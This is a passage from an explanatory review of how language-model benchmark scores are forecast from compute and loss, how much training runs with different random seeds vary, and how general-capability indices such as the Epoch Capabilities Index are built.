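Assuming that a model could eventually reach 100% may cause problems, since many benchmarks contain questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. Xu and colleagues tested a version of their formula that corrects for guessing but has no ceiling below 100%, which gives it the same shape as the Apple formula. The prediction error rose from 0.5 to 4.1 points on BBH and from 1.4 to 4.0 on MMLU-Pro. Krajewski and colleagues do offer a variant with a lower ceiling.

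The Apple team's results are compatible with Lourie, Hu and Cho's finding that only 39% of tasks followed a clean trend. The team chose 12 popular benchmarks, fitted each curve to models trained on a single mixture of data, and excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They acknowledge that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. When they instead trained the models on the web collection C4, which has little material suited to code or mathematics, performance on those subjects stayed at chance, and only 8 tasks rose more than 10 points above chance. A benchmark that is predictable with one training mix can therefore show no trend with another.

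### Is it better to skip the loss?

Krajewski and colleagues compared their direct formula with two versions of the two-step method. On their larger runs, the direct formula's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, and the two-step versions' by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step curves sometimes fit the small runs more closely than a direct curve did but still extrapolated less accurately. The researchers attribute this to errors from the first step growing in the second, as in the invented example.

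*Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* reports the opposite, that predicting in two steps is much more accurate than predicting the score from compute. In both papers the researchers' own method did better, which is what we'd expect if people take more care over their own method than over its rivals. Xu and colleagues had less of a stake in this comparison because they were promoting a third method, though it also predicts scores from compute, so they weren't quite neutral. In their tests, a single curve from compute missed by 3.1 points and a two-step forecast by 5.3.

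The evidence slightly favours the direct approach when the recipe stays fixed. The loss keeps improving while a small model's score is still at chance, but in practice this gives the two-step approach only a small advantage. A model that is still guessing helps to predict the loss, but predicting the score from the loss requires models whose scores have begun to rise. If no small model can do a task at all, neither approach can predict when a larger one will.

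### Watching the first fifth of the run

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast task scores instead of using a formula. They used published training runs of language models in six sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and with 24 training data sets. They had each run's scores on 66 tasks at every saved stage, which gave 9,504 curves of accuracy during training.

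The network receives a task's scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of test text. It then predicts a range of likely scores at a later stage. Keeping the separate probabilities might help because two models with the same average loss can predict different tokens poorly.

The researchers gave the network the first 20% of each run it had not trained on, and it predicted the scores over the remaining 80%. Its average error across the 66 tasks was 1.99 points, 44% lower than the 3.56 points for a logistic law, an S-shaped curve from average loss to score. The network could also predict scores for model families it had not trained on, including one that is not a pure transformer (the standard design for language models). On these families, the logistic law's error was around four times higher than on familiar recipes.

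The network makes its prediction after seeing a fifth of the run, not before training, so it extrapolates by a factor of five at most. By then the developer has already chosen the recipe and spent a fifth of the budget, but the prediction could still help them decide whether to stop a disappointing run.

Hu and colleagues say their comparison favors the logistic law, because they gave it the model's true average loss at the stage to be predicted. That is a real advantage, but they did not give it the run's early scores, which turn out to be more useful. They also trained a version of their network without loss information. Averaged over the ten benchmarks they list, the error was 3.6 points for the logistic law, 2.1 for the network without losses and 1.8 for the full network. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't come from token-level losses, although they do help, especially on HellaSwag,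 where they cut the error from 0.9 to 0.5 points.

Scores on some tasks remained hard to predict. On the reading test BoolQ, the network missed by 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 points from always guessing the task's average score in the training data. On MMLU, an error of 2.0 points is less impressive than it looks, because guessing the average missed by only 3.9.

Unusually, this work gives a range with each forecast, and the ranges are about right, since 77.6% of the actual scores fell inside intervals meant to contain 80%. Krajewski and colleagues list the lack of such intervals as a limitation of their own forecasts. But a low average error does not guarantee that a method can predict which of two training configurations will end up with the higher score. The network picked correctly 76.6% of the time, and the logistic law about 64%.

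### Choosing a design without forecasting a score

Developers often run small experiments to choose between two designs, and they may not need to predict any task's score to do so. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. If that is right, the design that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the accompanying abilities with less compute.

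They tried this on the old question of whether a transformer should rescale its internal signals before each main block of computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Such experiments take little compute, since one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million. On tasks easy enough for such small models, accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both designs. Pre-norm had the lower loss over the range they measured and was also easier to tune, which agrees with what the field had concluded after several years.

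Extrapolating further did not clearly show which design is better. Post-norm eventually overtakes pre-norm if each design has its own floor E in the scaling law, but pre-norm stays ahead if they share one. Estimates of the floor varied too widely between samples of 128 runs to tell which is the case. Far beyond the fitted range, comparing two scaling laws mostly means comparing their floors, so Lourie and colleagues advise against simply picking the design with the lower predicted loss.

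Other evidence suggests that loss doesn't fully determine ability, even on the same data. In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues found that small models could beat larger ones on the benchmark CEval at the same training loss. At equal loss, models trained with a constant learning rate also did better on GSM8K than models whose learning rate fell during training. These results may conflict with the pre-norm experiment's partly because that experiment used tiny models and easy tasks, and because training loss can differ from loss on new text. Until someone runs both tests on the same models, equal loss is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of equal ability.

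Lourie and colleagues limit their advice to changes in the model. When the training data changes, loss no longer tracks ability in the same way, as the comparison of C4 and RedPajama models on CoQA showed. A developer choosing between two data sets therefore can't rely on loss alone and has to predict task scores directly. Lourie and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limitation of small experiments, because without a usable loss or reliable task forecasts, developers can learn little from them about how a large run will turn out.

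## Differences between training runs that share a recipe

Forecasting methods predict one score per recipe, but a recipe can produce many different models. Two runs with different seeds may reach the same loss and still behave differently on a particular task.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes how many solutions can fit the training data equally well but behave differently outside it. The random seed may then determine which of these solutions a training run finds.

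For example, English speakers turn "The dog can chase the cats that will run" into a question by moving "can" to the front. Someone who had seen only sentences like this could conclude either that the first auxiliary verb moves or that the main clause's auxiliary moves, since both rules always give the right question for such sentences. The rules give different results for "The dog that can't swim will bark". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can't swim bark?", but moving the first auxiliary gives "Can't the dog that swim will bark?"

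Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on this problem, with 80 seeds for each setting. All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. The models also had to copy other sentences, and they were more likely to learn the correct rule when more of those sentences had a clause in the middle. When 90% of them did, most six-layer models got 100% of the test questions right, but some got 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. The larger models therefore applied a rule more consistently, but they didn't all apply the same one.

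### Fifty small language models

The grammar problem is deliberately ambiguous, so it doesn't show how much ordinary pretraining depends on the seed. To find out, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new copies of each of five Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. With the originals, this made ten runs at each size. All 50 runs used the same settings and text. Runs of the same size differed only in their starting parameters and in how the program shuffled and packed the documents.

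Accuracy was generally consistent across the runs at each size. The researchers found only two outliers, which they defined as runs with final scores on four benchmarks more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both had 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs with loss spikes, or sudden rises in the training loss. This is only weak evidence that larger models are less stable. The other four sizes had no outliers in 40 runs, but two outliers placed at random among the 50 runs would land in the same size group 18% of the time.

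A search for outliers would also miss a skill that only half the runs have learned. If five of ten runs score 90% and five score 5%, every run is one standard deviation from the mean and none counts as an outlier. The researchers also plotted the median and the middle half of the scores, which would make an even split obvious on the benchmarks they used. But on four of those eight benchmarks, all the models did no better than guessing, so seeds couldn't make much difference to the scores.

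Individual answers were less stable than accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the original run, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement, settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options per question, all chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so two runs with a kappa of 0.5 give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. They would disagree on more than a third of the test despite having about the same accuracy. The repeated BERT runs also had similar total scores but different answers to some questions, though they disagreed on far fewer.

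The researchers also looked for early signs of a bad run. They described each saved checkpoint by statistics of its parameters, such as their average size and variance, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers left this sequence long before their scores fell. In practice this gives little warning, because predicting the final score reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The states explained 99% of the variance in the scores of the 410-million-parameter runs, but a method can reach that figure by identifying the one or two very bad runs among the ten.

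### Equal loss, different predictions

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to measure how different the runs' predictions were. If one run gives each possible next token s the probability p(s) and another gives it q(s), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

sum over all s of p(s) · ln(p(s)/q(s))

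The divergence is zero only if the two runs give the same probability to every token. Suppose only two words can come next, and each does so half the time. One run gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the other gives them 40% and 60%. Both runs have an average loss of 0.71, but the divergence between them is 0.08.

Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases:

| Training steps | Predictions of runs with different seeds |
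|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Similar, because every run gives all tokens nearly equal probability |
| 16 to 256 | Become more alike as the runs learn how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Become less alike as the runs start to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Slowly become more alike again, faster in larger models |

The loss fell in all four phases, so the runs were getting better at predicting text even between steps 256 and 2,000, when they became less alike. Runs of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Runs converged well on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but stayed further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended up further apart than before training. This matters for tests of knowledge, since names and technical terms are mostly rare words. The sample was only 4,662 tokens of English text, but similar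 phases appeared on a grammar test and, for the later part of training, in a set of BERT models.

Differences between runs that share a recipe barely show up in the average loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens had losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008 when both the starting parameters and the data order differed. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters differed and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If these were independent sources of variation, changing both should have given about 0.0105. The estimates are rough, with five runs each, but they suggest that any small disturbance is enough to change the course of training. Combining the predictions of several runs lowered the loss, which could not happen if the runs all made the same predictions.

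### Runs that split into two groups

Zhao and colleagues argue that differences between seeds can explain emergence. They think a sudden rise in a task score can come from a gradual rise in the probability that a run learns the task.

In their main experiment, they trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits, with the answer written backwards and hints marking the position of each digit, then tested them on sums of 40 digits. They varied the number of layers and the width of each layer, and trained 200 models of each size. A similar experiment on counting used 250 seeds per size. Seeing the shape of a distribution requires this many repeats, which no developer of a large model could afford.

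At many model sizes, scores on 40-digit sums were bimodal. One group of runs had learned a method that worked for longer numbers, and the other had not. Successful runs first appeared quite suddenly, when models reached three layers or a width of two attention heads (the units that look up information elsewhere in the text). Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum size for the skill, though most runs at that size still failed. As models grew further, the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high.

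The split could have come from the scoring, since exact match counts a sum with one wrong digit as a failure. The researchers therefore replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, averaged over the test. The addition results still formed two groups, which suggests that the runs had learned different things. In the counting task, the split was less clean because the failed runs were more spread out on this measure.

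### How gradual odds can look like a jump

Suppose that a successful run scores 90% on some task and a failed one scores 5%, and that the chance of success rises with model size:

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Mean score over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 90% | 81.5% |

The mean rises steadily, but a researcher who trains one model of each size will never see a score near it. With independent runs, the possible results are:

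| Scores from one run per size | Probability |
|---|---|
| A single jump from 5% to 90%, at size 2 | 14.6% |
| A single jump from 5% to 90%, at size 3 | 34.0% |
| A single jump from 5% to 90%, at size 4 | 22.7% |
| At least one fall from 90% back to 5% | 24.6% |
| The same score at every size | 4.1% |

About 71% of researchers would report that the ability emerges, though they would disagree about the model size at which it does. About one in four would find that performance got worse at some point, and might look for a reason larger models struggle with the task. Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because a seed fixes the random numbers but models of different sizes use them differently.

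Repeating each run a few times is of limited help. With ten runs at size 2, the estimated mean would still have a standard error of about 12 points. With three runs at size 1, the researcher would see no successes 73% of the time, and would then probably conclude that models this small can't learn the task.

Zhao and colleagues also found that making the models wider first lowered the average score on the counting task and then raised it, giving a U-shaped curve. The share of runs that succeeded fell and then rose, while the scores of the successful runs kept improving. A U-shaped curve can therefore have a different cause from the one Wei, Kim and colleagues suggested, in which medium-sized models do an easier task instead of the intended one. We need repeated runs to tell which cause is at work, because if the models are doing an easier task, most runs of the middle size should do badly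 in the same way.

### The same pattern in pretrained models

To see whether this happens with natural language, Zhao and colleagues used two published models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Because training them from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, they replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They used 80 different sets of random values for each mixture.

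The results for the smaller model depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture:

| MMLU share of the training data | MMLU scores of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or higher |

At a share of 10%, the loss on MMLU questions also had a bimodal distribution, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The training loss of the same 80 runs had one smooth peak, so monitoring it alone would not have shown that the runs differed. The larger model had no failed group at this share. The paper gives the number of runs for this model as 80 in one place and 20 in another. If there were only 20, the lack of failures is weaker evidence, because at a 14% failure rate all 20 runs would succeed about 5% of the time.

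MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. A score near 0% means that the model isn't producing valid answers, and the upper group begins at the level of guessing. The split is therefore mainly between runs that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question and runs that hadn't. This is a narrow skill, different from learning law or chemistry. The runs also shared nearly all their pretrained parameters. The experiment shows that replacing and retraining part of a language model can give bimodal results, but whether complete pretraining runs split in the same way is still an open question.

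### Repeated runs of larger models

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan and colleagues trained ten models from scratch on 210 billion tokens each, using the Llama 2 7B architecture (about 7 billion parameters). The runs differed only in their starting parameters. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that performance on material unlike the training data can fluctuate substantially even at larger scales.

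Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that changing the starting parameters or the order of the data can shift accuracy by 2 to 4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Researchers often test new architectures at this scale and report gains of about 2%, so some of those gains may be due to chance.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times on 21 billion tokens. The accuracy scores, in percent, show how much depends on what we average over:

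| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| HellaSwag | 47.4 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 32.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| All grammar questions | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Grammar of quantifiers, such as "every" | 77.8 | 72.4 | 79.3 |
| Grammar of words such as "any" and "ever" | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 |

The average of ten benchmarks differed by half a point, while two of the grammar subtests differed by 7 and 8 points. These figures probably understate the differences between final models, because each is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training. Scores can also change a lot within a run. In a longer run of a same-size model, the overall grammar score fell from 79.5% to 64.4% between 84 and 100 billion tokens, while the average of the ten general benchmarks rose by more than 2 points. If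 the developer had stopped that run a little earlier, the model would have scored much higher on grammar.

The largest difference in these studies came from fine-tuning. At a company in Athens, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a version of Qwen with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. The model uses about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, and they trained only a small set of added parameters. They did this three times, changing only the seed:

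| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The gap of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions because of it. If the three subjects in the test have equal weight, the logic questions account for nearly all of the bad run's shortfall. The bad run also left out the requested final line much more often, so, as with the smaller Qwen models, some of the variation was in whether the model answered in the expected form. The researchers trace the difference in the logic score to questions where the statement was true. Changing the seed cut the share of these that the model labelled as true from 85% to 17%, while its results on the other kinds of question stayed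 about the same. The model answered "unknown" instead, which the researchers interpret as a change in its default answer and not a loss of ability.

Three runs are far too few to measure the spread. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Taking 4.4 as correct, the number of runs needed to detect a true difference d between two recipes is about

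2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 / d)² runs of each recipe

To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of d = 6.3 points, the largest effect in the project, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs 11 runs of each recipe. For d = 3.2 points, it needs 40 runs of each.

Fine-tuning is sometimes more consistent than this. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model on its own answers to mathematics problems and reports that the score varied by only 0.3 points across three independent runs.

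### Separating training luck from test luck

Even a single trained model can score differently each time it is tested, because most models generate text partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models on mathematics tests 20 times each, with a new random seed each time. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points, with the largest swings on tests of 30 and 40 questions. On a 30-question test, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

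Repeating the test removes most of this noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* averages 32 attempts at each question, and on a 30-question test the standard deviation between repeats was only 0.7 to 1.2 points. This is roughly what we'd expect, since averaging 32 independent attempts divides the noise by √32, or about 5.7.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos avoided this noise by having each model always choose the most probable token. All three models also answered the same questions, so the 7.7 points must come almost entirely from training.

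### Why some studies find stability and others don't

The PolyPythias runs look stable and Zhao and colleagues' runs don't, but the two groups measured different things. Van der Wal and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on broad benchmarks, which averages over many skills. In the invented example, a single run's score at size 3 has a standard deviation of 42 points. If a benchmark tested 100 such skills, and each run learned or missed them independently, the standard deviation of the benchmark score would be only about 4 points. The scores on each skill could be bimodal while the benchmark score had a single narrow peak. The pretraining loss averages over even more skills, which may be why it varies so little.

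The argument fails when many questions depend on one skill. A model that can't give its answer in the right form loses marks in every subject, so averaging over subjects doesn't help. This fits the results for the small Qwen models and the Greek model.

The tasks also differ in how well the training data determine the right behaviour. The data largely determine how to predict more text of the same kind, but a model can add 35-digit numbers perfectly with a method that fails at 40 digits. Researchers already knew that this kind of task depends heavily on the seed, and Allen-Zhu avoids it when comparing architectures for that reason. So the addition results are good evidence that large differences between seeds are possible, but not that they are typical.

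Seeds should also matter most for skills that a model is only just able to learn. In the invented example, the variance of a single run is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is largest when p is one half. It is zero when every run fails, as on the hardest PolyPythias benchmarks, or every run succeeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) fits this pattern. It compares three seeds in 3,264 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and an experimental set-up. On a learning score based on accuracy, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations it was 0.16 or more. The few phenomena with large gaps tended to have low accuracy, and two of them averaged about 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

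These explanations are compatible, and existing studies don't show how much each one contributes. A useful next step would be to test the 50 PolyPythias models on many narrow skills, choosing for each model size the skills that its runs have partly learned. Ten runs per size would be enough to detect an even split between outcomes, but there is about a 35% chance that none of the ten would show an outcome that occurs in one run in ten.

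### What we don't know about the largest models

Training runs become harder to repeat as models grow. Each of Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs used about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and Chinchilla, a 2022 model, used nearly 70 times as much. Experiments this small cannot directly show how much repeated runs would vary at the frontier.

Larger models may vary less between runs. In Fehlauer and colleagues' study, larger models agreed more by the end of training. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, more runs succeeded as models grew, so a skill that only some runs learn at one size may be learned reliably at ten times that size.

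But larger models also attempt harder tasks, so there may always be some skills that they learn in only some runs. Those are likely to be the newest skills, which people most want to forecast. More capacity doesn't guarantee that runs will agree. In the grammar experiment, models with less capacity formed a single mediocre group, while those with more capacity split into two groups with opposite rules. If two behaviours fit all the training data, a larger model has no more evidence than a smaller one about which behaviour its developer wants.

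Developers could learn something about how much runs vary without paying for a second full pretraining run. They could continue training from a late checkpoint several times with different data orders, or repeat only the fine-tuning, which costs much less. If the resulting models scored very differently on a task, the developer would know that the original model's score was partly luck. If they scored alike, chance might still have determined the result earlier in training, because the models would share everything before the checkpoint.

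## Differences between models trained with similar compute

Models that different developers train with the same amount of compute are rarely equally good. Some of the difference comes from the random seed, but the developers also choose different recipes. How they divide the compute between parameters and tokens, which architecture they use and how carefully they tune it determine how low the pretraining loss gets. How well a model with that loss performs on downstream tasks depends on the training text. Later training stages then change what the model can do, and its score also depends on how it is tested.

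Chinchilla and Gopher differed mainly in how their training compute was divided between parameters and tokens. Poor tuning can cause a similar gap in performance, though the gap is probably smaller in large models. In experiments by Lourie and colleagues, the number of training settings that effectively mattered fell to about one as models grew. Their largest model had only 268 million parameters, so they did not measure this trend in frontier models.

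### One scaling law for many families

Most model families come in only three to five sizes, which is too few to fit a reliable curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by pooling about 100 public models from different developers. They assumed that all families share a few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them. For a model m in family f, this gives three equations:

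- S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f
- B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m
- ln(E_m / (1 − E_m)) ≈ β · S_m + α

C_m is the model's training compute, and S_m is a short list of numbers describing its capabilities. B_im is its result on a standard benchmark i, and E_m is its error on another task, which we want to predict. The remaining symbols are fitted constants. Only θ_f and ν_f depend on the model's family f, and they appear only in the first equation. θ_f is how much capability the family gains when compute rises, and ν_f is its starting level. Once we know a model's capabilities, also knowing its family should not change the scores we predict for it.

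To estimate the capabilities, Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They applied it to the scores of 77 base models (models that have only been pretrained) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. All eight benchmarks had positive weights in the first component, so it is a kind of average score. The second mostly separated mathematics and code from common sense, and the third mainly reflected programming.

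Within each family, the first component rose in almost a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The lines differed a lot between families, as these values from the published fits show:

| Family | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Value at 10^23 FLOP | Value at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
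| BLOOM | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.04 |
| OPT | 0.13 | −0.15 | −0.02 |

For BLOOM and OPT, the last column extends the line past the largest model. On this component, a Llama 2 model would need about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to match a Qwen model trained with 10^23. The order also depends on compute. Qwen is ahead of Qwen1.5 at 10^23 FLOP but behind it at 10^24, so a developer who compared the two recipes only at 10^23 would have picked the one that does worse at 10^24.

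The straight-line fits are weaker evidence than they appear, because it is easy to draw a line close to a few points, and Llama 2 has only three. But the pattern held in all twelve families that the researchers plotted, including two trained mostly on code, which is stronger evidence than any single fit.

### Tests on held-out models

Ruan and colleagues tested the law on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), then predicted the scores of the other 30. For the two arithmetic tasks they lowered the limit to a quarter of that and left the mathematics benchmark GSM8K out of the capability measure, since otherwise the prediction would have been too easy. The typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) were:

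| Task | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The researchers also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report that the curves accurately predicted the newer models' scores. Task scores rose with capability along a smooth S-shaped curve, so some of the apparent jumps came from plotting only a handful of models across a wide range of compute.

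The same method predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. This is a much weaker test, because only GPT-4 and Claude 2 were held out on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other. The prediction for the second collection was off by about 6 points.

The comparison in the table is a little unfair to compute as a predictor, because a developer knows a planned model's compute in advance but can measure its capabilities only by training it and running the eight benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their law applies mainly to questions that arise after pretraining, such as whether a prompting technique will keep helping as models improve. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet requires θ_f and ν_f for its family, which nobody knows for a new recipe, so the law describes the recipe effect well but doesn't predict it.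 The law also assumes that a family has the same efficiency at all sizes and that no test questions have leaked into the training data.

### The general capability factor

When the first component accounts for most of the variance, researchers call it a general capability factor, a single number per model that explains most of the differences in benchmark scores. How much it explains depends heavily on which models are in the sample. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the first component captured only about half the variance in its own, larger collection of benchmarks.

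For example, suppose each of ten benchmark scores is the sum of a model's general level and a part specific to that benchmark, which has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the general level has a standard deviation of G points, the correlation between any two benchmarks is r = G²/(G² + 25), and the first principal component accounts for (1 + 9r)/10 of the variance.

| Spread of general level, G | Correlation between two benchmarks | Share of the first component |
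|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.90 | 91% |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 55% |

The benchmarks and the models' peculiarities are the same in both rows. The general factor looks much stronger in the first row only because that sample ranges from very weak to very strong models. Ruan and colleagues' base models had a wide range of compute, which may partly explain their higher figure, although the two studies also used different benchmarks.

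The same caution applies to correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The small drop between categories is weaker evidence for a general factor than it looks, because some of these benchmarks cover models released over several years, and an old model will score lower than a new one on almost any test. Some pairs also had as few as five models in common.

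The sample with a wide range of compute is the wrong one for studying why two models with similar compute differ. Most of the variance that factor analysis explains in that sample is between models with very different amounts of compute, and we could have predicted those differences without it.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to give every model a single capability score. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. The scores were difficult to compare because few models had been tested on the same benchmarks. The dataset covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

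They borrowed a formula from item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values whose predicted scores are closest to the known scores. Scores from models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one show how far apart the two are in difficulty, which makes it possible to compare a model tested only on the easy one with a model tested only on the hard one.

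A benchmark's slope determines how well it separates models of similar capability. In the worked example in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These two values are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores, and neither would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Only the differences between models are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

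The current version combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It gives a range of plausible values for each model and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability. The calculation does not use training compute or release date.

One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. In the original data, it explained on average 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues chose to use one number for simplicity, and they don't believe that capability is really one number.

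### What the general factor leaves out

Benchmarks on which general capability predicts scores poorly help show how developers differ. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These deviations depend on the combination of model and task, and models from the same developer partly share them.

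Epoch AI looked for such patterns across all the benchmarks at once. After the general component, the analysis found one more that was slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. The rest looked like noise. Its largest weights were:

| Benchmark | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company (office tasks) | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse (using a computer) | 0.37 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 0.35 |
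| Factorio Learning Environment (a factory-building game) | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | −0.26 |
| VPCT (visual reasoning about physics) | −0.28 |
| VideoMME (understanding video) | −0.35 |

Models with a high value are better at acting as agents, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than other models of the same general level. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

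The statistical evidence for this pattern is only borderline. Many models lacked scores on many of the tests, and the analysis estimated the missing scores from the most similar models, which could blur or exaggerate real differences between developers. But the pattern is consistent with Anthropic's known priorities and with the residuals on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench. The analysis of those residuals shares some models and scores with this one, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent.

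Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for single fields. In an example from its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model has a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. Its mathematics scores are what we'd expect from a model at 160, and it does less well on everything else. Epoch AI points out that a highly specialised model can get a low general index despite being excellent at its speciality. The index can also overstate a model's ability, because developers can train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Two models with the same index may therefore differ on the task a user cares about.

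### Is the factor a single ability?

Human test scores also have a common factor. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed general intelligence, or g, as the cause. The first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in a set of human tests. Language models may have something like g as well, but the similarity alone doesn't establish this.

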